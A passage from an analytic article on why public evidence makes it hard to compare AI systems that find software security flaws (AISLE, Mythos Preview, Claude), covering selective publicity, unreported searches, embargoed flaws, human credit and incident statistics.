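Choosing which projects to publicise distorts comparisons even more. Suppose one system finds an average of 3 flaws per project and another finds 1.5, with the counts varying by chance (a Poisson distribution). The weaker system would find more flaws in any given project about 17% of the time. If both searched ten projects, it would find more in at least one of them about 84% of the time, and its maker could truthfully publicise that result. AISLE cites an outside ranking by the University of California, Berkeley, which places it first in three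 of eight categories. This is better evidence than a project AISLE chose itself, but citing three categories out of eight is still selective.

Searches that find nothing usually go unreported. A public catalogue therefore doesn't show whether a system found ten flaws in 20 searches or in 2,000, a hundredfold difference in productivity. Successes can be missing too, because finders normally keep a flaw secret until the software's owner has fixed it. In April 2026, Resilient Cyber reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Fort acknowledges that both companies may have findings that are not yet public.

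Few outsiders could run a fair comparison because few had access to Mythos Preview. Fort says that a US government directive later suspended access for people who are not US nationals. The organisations that did have access mostly used it to secure their own software, so they had little reason to put the same effort into a weaker model.

Public records also credit people, so they rarely show how much the model did alone. In the FreeBSD advisories that AISLE lists, two credits read "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", and another names an AISLE researcher without mentioning a model. Carlini is a well-known security researcher, and a novice with the same model might have found much less. To separate their contributions, a company would have to record whether the person or the model chose the code, rejected false alarms and wrote the final report.

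The number of cyber incidents has stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI data linked in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October (Stewart, 2026). This is some evidence against an immediate surge in harm, but it does not show that the models are weak. Safeguards and faster patching could be stopping attacks, and some victims notice an intrusion only months later. Incident counts also cannot show which model is the most dangerous, because victims seldom learn which one an attacker used, if any.
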